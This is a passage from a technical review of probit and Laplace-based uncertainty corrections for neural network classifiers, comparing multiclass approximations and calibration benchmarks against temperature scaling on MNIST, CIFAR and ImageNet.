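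Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the added variance to the outputs of the hidden layers to make it useful closer to the data. An unfamiliar image may have ordinary pixel values but unusual hidden-layer outputs, and the cubic term then raises its variance. Kristiadi and colleagues tune each layer's scale s after training, either on validation labels alone or with an added reward for uniform predictions on shuffled and blurred images like those in CEDA.

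### Tests of the extension

When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up test images from four datasets, the last-layer method's confidence settled above that of a uniform prediction, most clearly on MNIST. The extension brought it down to the uniform level on all four. In a separate test on noise multiplied by 2,000, adding the extension to a KFAC posterior over all layers lowered mean confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN.

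The predictions averaged only ten sampled networks, which can explain why those figures are far from the theoretical 10%. If ten networks each pick one of ten classes at random, the most common class gets 2.75 picks on average, or 27.5%. The SVHN result matches what a uniform prediction would produce with so few samples.

The effect on familiar images depends on how one chooses the scales. The next table compares mean confidence with the trained network's accuracy, both in per cent. The extension changed that accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

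| Trained on | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Last layer | Extension, labels only | Extension, labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 85.9 |
| SVHN | 97.1 | 98.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 62.8 |

The extension lowers confidence by at most one point more than the last-layer correction when it is tuned on labels alone. Tuning it with noise as well leaves the classifier clearly underconfident, by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues expected some such trade-off. Unfamiliar images often lie close to the training data, and a single scale per layer can't give them a high variance while keeping the variance low for familiar images nearby. The researchers recommend tuning on labels alone when calibration on familiar inputs matters more.

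Their ECE values support the same conclusion, but they can't be standard ECE. The published value for the uncorrected MNIST network is 5.4%, but given the network's accuracy and mean confidence, standard ECE could be at most 1.4%. The ECE values in the earlier paper have the same problem. By that measure, the last-layer correction matched temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, did worse on SVHN and did better on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy is cruder, but its meaning is clear.

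### Unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances

In practice, most unfamiliar inputs are photographs of the wrong kind of object or scans from a different machine, and results about the limit at infinite distance do not directly apply to them. Ulmer and Cinà add that features with only a few possible values, such as a patient's blood group, have no such limit, so one would have to compare the training distribution with the new one directly.

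The variance grows with the size of the features, which makes the correction strong far from the training data but can also make it weak on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce a weaker signal in the later layers. If the last-layer features shrink by half, the mean logit halves but the variance falls to a quarter. An input with a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 10 would then have a mean logit of 2 and a variance of 2.5, and the divisor would drop from 2.22 to 1.41. Its confidence would be lower than before, but mostly because of the smaller logit.

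In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments on ordinary images, the last-layer correction lowered confidence more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 itself. But the network was still 46% confident on average in its answers on house numbers, all of which were wrong. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two datasets, rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Across eight such comparisons, it rose by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. The gain was much larger on scaled CIFAR-10 noise, where AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%.

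The correction can do almost nothing on noise images within the normal range of pixel values, even when it works well on similar images scaled far beyond that range. Kristiadi and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, within the valid range, to make the uncorrected network as confident as possible. With the last-layer correction, the CIFAR-10 network was still 99.7% confident on the resulting images. When they ran the same search around noise scaled by 2,000, the corrected network's confidence was 17.4%.

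Training on noise has the opposite strengths, so the two methods complement each other. A CIFAR-100 network trained with ACET had a mean confidence of 1.5% on the searched images but 99.3% on the scaled noise. Adding the last-layer correction lowered confidence on the scaled noise to 5.4% and left confidence on the searched images at 1.5%, while confidence on real CIFAR-100 images fell only from 82.0% to 79.6%. On MNIST, the combination failed to lower confidence on the scaled noise, which stayed at 100%.

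The infinite-feature extension helps with some unfamiliar images, mainly those that look least like the training data. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method accepts when its confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Last layer | Extension, labels only | Extension, labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 23.3 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
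| MNIST | Clothing | 19.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Unscaled noise | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 24.8 | 25.1 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 34.7 | 34.5 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 |

With the extension, the digit classifier no longer accepts noise or images of clothing, but it accepts nearly as many handwritten letters as before. The CIFAR-100 network accepts slightly more house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs than before. The extension guarantees uniform predictions at infinity, but it can leave results on harder inputs close to the training data almost unchanged or make them slightly worse.

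Corrupted versions of familiar images are another realistic case, and the ordinary last-layer correction provides most of the improvement on them. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, Kristiadi and colleagues found that the network was right 73.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 88.7%. The last-layer correction lowered the confidence to 80.0% and the NLL from 1.07 to 0.87. With the extension tuned on labels, the confidence was 79.6% and the NLL was still 0.87. Temperature scaling gave a confidence of 84.2% and an NLL of 0.91. All three methods left the network overconfident, but the last-layer correction closed more than half of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

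Other ways of treating the weights as uncertain have similarly mixed results. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained variational networks on at most 5,000 images and used the entropy of the averaged prediction to detect unfamiliar ones. With 5,000 MNIST digits for training, the AUROC for detecting images of clothing was 94%, compared with 79% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the gains on four unfamiliar datasets were between 0.3 and 1.1 points. In the MNIST comparison, only the variational network had a tuned prior, so some of its gain may come from better regularisation rather than from averaging.

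*CLAPS* (2025) reports a regression experiment in which last-layer uncertainty stayed modest when the shift did not show up in the features. More generally, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, acknowledge that Bayesian networks tend to be worse than other methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They suspected this was because only the competing methods train on such inputs. When they tried four ways of including unfamiliar data in Bayesian training, the resulting networks became competitive.

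## Extending the correction to many classes

The probit correction works on a single logit, but most classifiers have many classes, with a logit for each. Several formulas extend the correction to this case, though none is exact. The most widely used one can change the predicted class even when the exact average would not.

### Why the softmax average has no closed form

With K classes, uncertain weights give the logits z_1, …, z_K a joint Gaussian distribution with means m_k, variances v_k and covariances c_ki. The prediction for class k is the average of its softmax probability over that distribution. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^(z_k) gives

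softmax_k(z) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠k} e^(−(z_k − z_i)))

The softmax probability of a class is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials of every other logit minus that class's logit. With two classes, S has one term, and the probit correction applies to the difference between the logits. With K > 2 classes, S has K − 1 terms, which are exponentials of correlated Gaussian variables, and no known formula gives the average of 1/(1 + S).

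Switching to Gaussian curves worked for two classes but doesn't help with many. The natural Gaussian counterpart of the softmax is the multinomial probit model, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every logit and picks the largest. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the probability that a given noisy logit is the largest generally has no closed form either.

One special case is easy. If only z_k is uncertain, the other logits contribute a constant, and

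softmax_k(z) = σ(z_k − log Σ_{i≠k} e^(z_i))

The ordinary probit correction then applies with v = v_k, which makes this case a convenient check on the general formulas.

### Comparing classes in pairs

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, reduce the problem to comparisons between two classes at a time. They credit Daunizeau with the main steps. Since 1/σ(d) = 1 + e^(−d), the softmax is also

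softmax_k(z) = 1 / (2 − K + Σ_{i≠k} 1/σ(z_k − z_i))

The K − 1 ones in the sum, together with 2 − K, leave the single 1 of the earlier expression. The mean-field step then replaces each sigmoid with its own average, as if the average of a function were the function of the averages. Each of those averages involves one Gaussian difference, so the probit correction handles it:

p_k ≈ 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠k} exp(−(m_k − m_i) / √(1 + πv_ki/8)))

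Here v_ki is the variance of the difference between logits k and i. The three variants differ only in what they use for it.

| Variant | v_ki | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| mf0 | v_k | The rival's variance, and the covariance |
| mf1 | v_k + v_i | The covariance |
| mf2 | v_k + v_i − 2c_ki | Nothing |

The resulting K numbers may not sum to one, so a last step divides each by their total. For two classes, mf2 is exactly the probit correction applied to the difference between the logits. In mf0, every comparison for class k uses the same divisor, so before the last step p_k is an ordinary softmax with temperature √(1 + πv_k/8). Lu and colleagues describe this as temperature scaling that adapts to the input and the class. Both mf0 and mf1 need only K variances, whereas mf2 also needs the covariance of every pair of classes, about half a million numbers per image with 1,000 classes.

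The mean-field step can be very inaccurate when one logit is much more uncertain than the rest. In an example with ten classes, class A has a mean logit of 1 and a variance of 10, class B has a logit of 0.8, and the other eight have logits of −1. Only A's logit is uncertain, so the special case above gives the true average.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| True average | 0.43 | 0.25 |
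| mf0 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| mf1 and mf2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Averaging over the uncertain logit raises A's probability, because a high logit gives A nearly all the probability, while a low one can reduce it by at most 0.34. The pairwise formula moves A's probability of winning each of its nine comparisons towards 0.5. It then combines the comparisons as if they were independent and A had to win them all, although the same uncertain logit determines all nine.

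Averaging over uncertain weights never makes a two-class classifier more confident than its mean logits would, but it can when there are ten classes. The true average can also change the predicted class, even when the posterior is centred on the trained weights.

Lu and colleagues found little difference between the variants when they applied them to the last layer of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

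| | CIFAR-100, ECE (%) | ImageNet, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 10.4 | 3.03 |
| mf0 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| mf1 | 2.20 | 1.17 |
| mf2 | 2.22 | 1.17 |

All three variants had an NLL of 0.91 on both datasets, compared with 1.03 and 0.92 for the trained networks. Lu and colleagues leave for further work the question of why the crudest variant had the lowest ECE. Not all of the improvement over the trained networks came from the variants, because Lu and colleagues also tuned two constants on held-out data, one that scales the covariance and one that divides all the logits. Dividing the logits is temperature scaling, which by itself brought ECE down to 3.13% and 2.09%.

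Lu and colleagues also compared the variants with sampling on a small digit classifier. For telling digits from letters, sampling's AUROC rose from 93.5% with 20 samples to 96.2% with 500, while all three variants reached 96.9%. They suspect that sampling had not yet converged, but a formula can also beat sampling because its errors happen to help on the task.

### Dividing each logit by its own factor

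Most software and many papers use a simpler formula, which divides each logit by its own factor and applies the ordinary softmax:

p ≈ softmax(m_1/√(1 + πv_1/8), …, m_K/√(1 + πv_K/8))

*Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020) traces this formula to Mark Gibbs's 1997 doctoral thesis. It looks like the obvious generalisation and is easy to confuse with mf0. To compute p_k, mf0 divides all the logits by class k's factor, whereas this formula divides each logit by a different factor within the same softmax.

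Suppose two classes have mean logits of 10 and 9, with variances of 4 and 0. The difference between the logits has mean 1 and variance 4. Numerical integration gives the first class an average probability of 0.648.

| Method | Corrected logits | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10, 9 | 0.731 |
| Exact average | – | 0.648 |
| Each logit by its own factor | 6.24, 9 | 0.059 |
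| Both logits by 1.60 | 6.24, 5.61 | 0.651 |
| mf0 | – | 0.708 |
| mf1 and mf2 | – | 0.651 |

The per-class formula turns a mild preference for the first class into 94% confidence in the second.

This happens because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, so the same classifier could have had logits of 1 and 0. Dividing each logit by its own factor destroys this property, because the division changes a logit more the further it is from zero. Logits of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, and −10 and −11 all represent the same prediction, but the formula gives a different result for each pair. With 1 and 0, it gives the first class 0.651, which is right. With 0 and −1 it gives 0.731, which is no correction at all, and with −10 and −11 it gives 0.992, which is higher than the uncorrected network's probability.

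Using the same divisor for all classes avoids the problem, since a common shift still cancels and the order of the logits can't change. Some last-layer methods do this automatically because they use the same weight covariance for every class. The pairwise variants also avoid the problem, because they subtract the logits before dividing. They can still put two close classes in the wrong order, as the ten-class example showed, but their results don't depend on an arbitrary constant added to every logit.

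In *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022) derive the per-class formula, and the derivation shows where the flaw enters. It follows the same route as mf1 as far as the pairwise differences, and then makes one further approximation:

(m_k − m_i) / √(1 + π(v_k + v_i)/8) ≈ m_k/√(1 + πv_k/8) − m_i/√(1 + πv_i/8)

The left side depends only on the difference between the means, and the right side doesn't.

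Ordinary training partly hides this problem because weight decay on the last layer pulls the average of the logits towards zero. With logits of 0.5 and −0.5, the formula gives 0.69 instead of 0.059. With many classes, though, the top two logits can be close together and far above zero while the rest are below it, and the formula then ranks the more uncertain of the top two classes lower.

Even when all the variances are equal, so that the shift problem disappears, the per-class formula can shrink logits too little. If two independent logits each have a variance of 10, their difference has a variance of 20. For a mean difference of 4, the probit correction with the correct variance, v = 20, gives a confidence of 0.79. The per-class formula uses v = 10 and gives 0.86. That variance would be correct if the two logits had a correlation of one half.

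Kristiadi and colleagues use this formula in the theorem about the infinite-feature extension. The flaw does not affect that theorem, because every corrected logit there tends to zero whatever its uncorrected value.

The formula also does well in some experiments. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to two networks and compared the formula with averaging over 10,000 samples. On Fashion-MNIST, the formula had an ECE of 3.3% and an NLL of 0.281, compared with 10.5% and 0.311 for sampling. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 3.8% for the formula and 4.9% for sampling, and the NLL was 0.161 for both.

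With 10,000 samples, the sampled average is very close to the exact one for that posterior, so the formula can only have done better because its error happened to improve the result. Kristiadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Laplace approximations are often too uncertain on large networks, and the formula ignores part of the uncertainty, so the two errors partly cancel. They also show a toy problem where the formula is underconfident close to the training data, so the cancellation isn't reliable.

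A more accurate posterior removed the need for the formula. Just ten samples of the last-layer weights from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that doesn't assume a Gaussian posterior, gave an ECE of 3.4% and 4.2% on the two datasets. NLL was 0.275 and 0.158, lower than with the formula.

### The Laplace bridge

All the formulas so far produce a single probability for each class. The Laplace bridge, which Hobbhahn and colleagues adapted from earlier work by MacKay, produces a whole distribution over the class probabilities. It maps the Gaussian over the logits to a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for sets of probabilities that sum to one. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter α_k per class, and the bridge sets

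α_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(m_k)/K²) · Σ_i e^(−m_i))

The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. Smaller variances increase this sum, which correctly makes the distribution narrower. Computing the parameters was about 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples.

The bridge's weakness is its predicted probability. If all classes have the same variance, 1/v cancels in the division by the sum, so the variance does not affect the prediction. The term 1 − 2/K also gives every class a minimum share, however unlikely the class is. Suppose 99 of 100 classes have equal logits and the softmax gives the remaining class 0.99. The bridge gives that class 0.50, even if the variance is almost zero.

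Hobbhahn and colleagues' results fit this. Their CIFAR-100 network was right 76.6% of the time, and its mean confidence was 76% with sampling but 59% with the bridge. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a version of the bridge that first rescales the means and variances. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for sampling from the same kind of model.

### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that is easier to average, rather than looking for a better approximation to the softmax average.

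One way to approximate the average softmax output is to average the numerator and denominator separately, since the average of e^z over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is exactly e^(m + v/2). If every class has the same variance, however, the factor e^(v/2) cancels and no correction remains. The denominator also grew into the billions during training, which makes the approximation very poor. A penalty that kept the denominator under control made it possible to train on ImageNet, but the expected calibration error (ECE) with a Laplace approximation was still 0.058.

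They therefore replace the exponential with a function φ that stays between 0 and 1, either the sigmoid or the Gaussian cumulative curve Φ:

p_k = φ(z_k) / Σ_j φ(z_j)

The average of Φ(z_k) is exactly Φ(m_k/√(1 + v_k)), and the probit correction approximates the average of σ(z_k). Dividing the average of the top by the average of the bottom gives the closed-form prediction, here for the sigmoid:

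p_k ≈ σ(m_k/√(1 + πv_k/8)) / Σ_j σ(m_j/√(1 + πv_j/8))

For example, logits of 2, −1 and −3 have sigmoids of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.05, so the first class has a probability of 0.74 after normalization. If each logit has a variance of 4, the average sigmoids are 0.78, 0.35 and 0.13, and the first class's probability falls to 0.62.

Each logit again has its own divisor, but that is valid here because the size of a logit has meaning by itself in this model. σ(z_k) measures whether the input belongs to class k at all. Logits of 3 and −3 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and adding 3 to both lowers it to 0.67. Because shifting all the logits changes the predictions, the result of the division doesn't depend on an arbitrary shift.

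### How accurate the closed form is

Two errors remain. One comes from the probit correction and disappears if φ is Φ. The other comes from dividing one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, and it is zero whenever the total Σ_j φ(z_j) is the same for all weight settings, even if the individual terms vary.

The theorem of Mucsányi and colleagues covers the sigmoid version and bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true average and the closed form. It assumes that all the logit means and variances lie in a bounded, closed set. Let q be the exact average of the sigmoid and q̂ its probit approximation. The divergence is then at most

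M + O(Var(Σ_j σ(z_j))), with M = log((1 + δ/u) / (1 − Δ))

as the variance of the total tends to zero. Here δ is the largest value of q̂ − q on the set, u is the smallest value of q, and Δ, which must be below 1, is the largest value of (q − q̂)/q. If the variance of every single term tends to zero, the second part of the bound shrinks almost as fast as the square of the largest of them.

M doesn't depend on the number of classes, which matters for a method meant for ImageNet. But it can be large. For mean logits between −7 and 7 and variances up to 1, M is about 1.8, because u is tiny. The measured divergence was far smaller. On ImageNet, with a small vision transformer, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each formula with an average over 10,000 samples from the same model:

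| Model and formula | Divergence from the sampled average |
|---|---|
| Normalised Φ, closed form | 0.0057 |
| Normalised sigmoid, closed form | 0.0064 |
| Softmax, mean-field | 0.0330 |
| Softmax, Laplace bridge | 1.7900 |

The formula they label mean-field, as printed, is the one that divides each logit by its own factor, so the table doesn't show how mf1 or mf2 would have performed.

### Matching a Dirichlet

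The closed form gives only an average, so it doesn't show how much the weight settings disagree. To capture that, Mucsányi and colleagues also fit a Dirichlet distribution. They compute the average of φ(z_k)², exactly for Φ and with Daunizeau's approximation for the sigmoid, and divide it by the square of the average total. This gives an approximate mean square for each class probability P_k, in addition to the approximate mean from the closed form.

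This makes two conditions per class, but a Dirichlet has only one parameter per class. They resolve this by keeping all the means and fitting a single number for the spread, the sum of the parameters. For one class, the matching sum would be

(E[P_k] − E[P_k²]) / (E[P_k²] − E[P_k]²)

and they take the geometric mean of this over all classes. A probability that averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a sum of 23, and with a standard deviation of 0.24 the sum is about 3. Unlike the Laplace bridge, this method leaves the closed-form prediction unchanged, because the Dirichlet has exactly those means.

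The Dirichlet gives formulas for quantities that otherwise need sampling, such as the mutual information between weights and label. Mucsányi and colleagues used these quantities to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted ones. With the sigmoid and a Laplace approximation, the AUROC was 63.9% for the Dirichlet's mutual information, 63.5% for the entropy of the closed-form prediction and 63.2% for the best measure computed from 1,000 samples. The Dirichlet also had the highest AUROC with two other methods, by less than one percentage point in each case. Mucsányi and colleagues name as a limitation that neither the Dirichlet nor the closed form represents correlations between classes.

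### Gains from the formula and gains from the training

Changing the output function also changes how the network learns. Mucsányi and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −log φ(z_true) − Σ_{i≠true} log(1 − φ(z_i))

Any improvement over a softmax network could therefore come from the formula, from the training or from both. To isolate the formula, one has to hold the trained network and its covariance fixed and change only how one computes the average. This is the comparison for ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a last-layer Laplace approximation:

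| Averaging method | ECE, sigmoid | ECE, Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 0.0101 | 0.0114 |
| 10 samples | 0.0165 | 0.0112 |
| 100 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.0153 | 0.0118 |

With the sigmoid, the closed form is better calibrated than an average over 1,000 samples, by several times the variation between runs. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 changed nothing, so the sampled average had already converged. The closed form's advantage therefore comes from its approximation error, not from a more accurate estimate of the true average. With Φ, where the closed form doesn't use the probit approximation, the two methods agree to within the variation between runs.

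The probit correction's error in the tails may explain the gap. For a mean logit of −7 and a variance of 1, the exact average of the sigmoid is 0.0015, while the correction gives 0.0026. The difference hardly matters for one class, but 999 such classes add 1.5 to the total with the exact average and 2.6 with the correction. A larger total lowers the confidence in the top class, which helps only if the network was overconfident.

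The first row of the next table compares networks without weight uncertainty, which isolates the effect of training. The other rows add three ways of obtaining the logit variances. HET trains the network to output the variances, and SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. All values are NLL, and the softmax networks use whichever averaging method worked best for them.

| Network and source of the variances | Softmax | Φ | Sigmoid |
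|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, none | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.915 |
| ImageNet, small transformer, Laplace | 0.820 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet, small transformer, HET | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet, small transformer, SNGP | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, Laplace | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100, HET | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100, SNGP | 0.972 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The sigmoid network's NLL is 0.022 lower than the softmax network's before any averaging, so its training accounts for that much of the improvement. The plain Φ and softmax networks are practically tied, but Φ beats the softmax in every row with uncertain logits. Accuracy also rose, from 79.6% to 80.7% for the transformer with Laplace and from 78.9% to 80.7% with SNGP, which suggests that the networks themselves were better. The formula is not an obvious explanation, since it only reproduces what sampling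 would give. The sigmoid does worse than the softmax in three of the six rows with uncertain logits.

Unlike a Laplace approximation alone, the method requires further training. Mucsányi and colleagues took a softmax-pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 passes through ImageNet with each output function. Sampling is often safer for someone who has to keep an existing softmax network. It avoids both the per-class flaw and the mean-field error, and drawing 1,000 sets of logits for 1,000 classes, with independent errors, took only 6% to 8% of the ResNet-50's total prediction time.

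## Does the correction calibrate better than a fitted temperature?

For two classes, the probit correction amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature that varies with the input x:

T(x) = √(1 + πv(x)/8)

Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case in which T is the same for every input. It needs only one number, fitted on labelled held-out examples, so a weight covariance is worth estimating only if the varying temperature gives better probabilities. Published comparisons show no consistent advantage on familiar data. The evidence for a varying temperature is somewhat stronger on shifted data, but the strongest recent results come from a method that also changes the trained weights.

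### When a varying temperature helps

Suppose a two-class network gives every test input a logit of 4, so its confidence is always 0.982. The training data cover half the inputs well, and the network is right on 96% of those. They barely cover the other half, where the network is right on 75%. The best single temperature is 2.25, which lowers the confidence to 0.855 for every input. The correction can match the accuracy on each half if the logit variance is about 1.5 for the first and 31 for the second.

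| | Confidence, well covered | Confidence, barely covered | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.127 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Correction, right variances | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.365 | 0 |
| Correction, variances swapped | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.583 | 0.21 |

The fitted temperature's ECE is zero only because the errors of the two halves cancel inside one bin, but the difference is visible in the NLL. If the covariance assigns the large variance to the wrong half, the result is hardly better than no correction. A varying temperature therefore beats a constant one only if v is larger where the network is more overconfident, and by roughly the right amount.

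A temperature that varies by input can also be fitted directly to held-out labels. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses T(x) = a(1 − r(x)) + b, where r(x) is the quantile of the input's confidence, and chooses a and b by minimising NLL. Two inputs with the same confidence get the same temperature, however unfamiliar one of them is, so this method could not separate the two halves in the example.

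*JUCAL* (2026) uses two constants to calibrate an ensemble. One is a temperature for each member's logits, and the other adjusts how far the members spread around their mean. The counterpart for the probit correction would be the logit

m / √(c₁² + c₂πv/8)

This version reduces to temperature scaling when c₂ = 0 and to the ordinary correction when c₁ = c₂ = 1. It could also raise the confidence of an underconfident network, because c₁ can be below 1.

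### What a clean test would compare

A clean test would start from one set of trained weights and compare the plain network with versions that add a fitted temperature, the correction, or both. Researchers would use the same held-out labels to set the temperature and the prior variance, then measure NLL and ECE on familiar data and on shifted data that still belong to the network's classes. If all logits share a single divisor, every version predicts the same classes, so any difference in NLL comes from the confidences alone.

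Lu and colleagues came close to this on familiar images, where their best variant had less than half the ECE of temperature scaling alone. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, the last-layer correction had a slightly better NLL than a fitted temperature on corrupted photographs, but it greatly reduced confidence on real images in the two-class tests. Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment compared the closed form with sampling, not with a fitted temperature.

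### The Laplace Redux benchmarks

Daxberger and colleagues ran the best-known benchmark of the Laplace approximation in 2021. They trained a LeNet on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, then applied two last-layer Laplace approximations, both with the probit formula. In the default version, they used KFAC and chose the prior variance by marginal likelihood. In the other, which they had found most robust to shifted data, they used a full covariance computed from the empirical Fisher matrix.

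The empirical Fisher replaces the factor p(1 − p) in each example's curvature with (y − p)², where y is the training label. For a positive example with p = 0.99, the factor drops from 0.0099 to 0.0001. A network that fits nearly all its training labels therefore gets much less curvature and much larger variances.

The next table gives the mean confidence on unfamiliar images and the AUROC for separating them from familiar ones, both as percentages averaged over three unfamiliar datasets. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weight settings visited late in training. The Monte Carlo method is a stochastic variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that needs less computation.

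| Method | Confidence, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 75.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 | 92.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.7 | 65.4 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Variational network | 73.2 | 58.8 | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Stochastic Monte Carlo | 69.2 | 69.4 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 75.8 | 68.1 | 96.5 | 91.3 |
| Laplace, default | 67.5 | 69.0 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
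| Laplace, empirical Fisher | 56.1 | 55.7 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The empirical Fisher version lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by about 20 points but hardly changed the AUROC, so confidence must also have fallen on many familiar images. The variational network also became much less confident on CIFAR-10's unfamiliar images, but it had the worst AUROC in the column. Only the ensemble improved clearly on both measures, and it requires training five networks.

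On the ordinary test sets, the default Laplace version had the lowest ECE of all seven methods and kept the trained network's accuracy. The empirical Fisher version did best on rotated digits and corrupted photographs, but its calibration was slightly worse on the ordinary test sets. The benchmark did not include a fitted temperature, which might have matched the default version's ECE.

Daxberger and colleagues did include a fitted temperature in a second set of experiments, which used already trained networks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. The four classification tasks were finding tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals, recognising land use in satellite images from other years and regions, detecting toxic comments about different demographic groups, and rating reviews by new customers. The researchers set both the temperature and the prior precision by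 minimising NLL on held-out data from the familiar distribution, so each method had one constant, fitted on the same labels.

The Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the trained networks, and Daxberger and colleagues describe it as competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. It was therefore a reasonable alternative to a fitted temperature, but not clearly better. They averaged over 10,000 sampled sets of logits, so their experiments test the covariance but not the probit formula.

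### A rerun on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) reuses the default recipe from *Laplace Redux* as a baseline for a new method. Both rows for each dataset below use the same trained 18-layer ResNet. The AUROC measures how well the model separates the familiar images from house numbers.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
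|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained network | 94.3% | 0.211 | 0.030 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, corrected | 94.3% | 0.194 | 0.022 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, trained network | 74.2% | 1.036 | 0.095 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrected | 73.9% | 1.479 | 0.364 | 87.4% |

The correction improved calibration slightly on CIFAR-10 but made it much worse on CIFAR-100, where the corrected network had an ECE of 0.364 and an accuracy of 73.9%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.261 to the ECE, so the network must have been heavily underconfident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 38%.

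The probit formula caused part of the damage. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, David replaced it with sampling, which lowered NLL from 1.42 to 1.28 and ECE from 0.34 to 0.24. Both values were still much worse than the trained network's, so even accurate averaging could not make up for such a wide posterior. The prior had been chosen using the marginal likelihood, without any held-out labels, and that procedure does not check whether the resulting confidence matches accuracy.

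David's new method samples weights around a curved path of low loss and reached an ECE of 1.7% on CIFAR-100. But David chose the width of the sampling region by validation NLL, which gave the method an advantage because held-out labels directly controlled how uncertain its predictions were. The benchmark tables don't include a fitted temperature. This is a serious gap, since Guo and colleagues had used one to reduce another ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.3%.

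Other recent benchmarks have similar gaps. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares a last-layer Laplace approximation with ensembles and slower sampling methods, and finds that sampling gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates, but it does not address whether a constant temperature would have been enough. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) includes both Laplace and a fixed temperature as baselines, but its Laplace predictions average 20 samples instead of using the probit formula, and on ImageNet it keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix to save resources.

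### A probit last layer trained as a filter

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, October 2026) compared a new Bayesian last layer with a fitted temperature, using DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. The new method learns the means and covariance of the last-layer weights, updating both after each small batch of training examples.

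They replace the softmax with a model built from the Gaussian cumulative curve Φ. Each class has a score a_k, the weighted sum of the features, and the class probabilities are

p_k = ρ(a_k) / Σ_j ρ(a_j), with ρ(a) = Φ(a)/Φ(−a)

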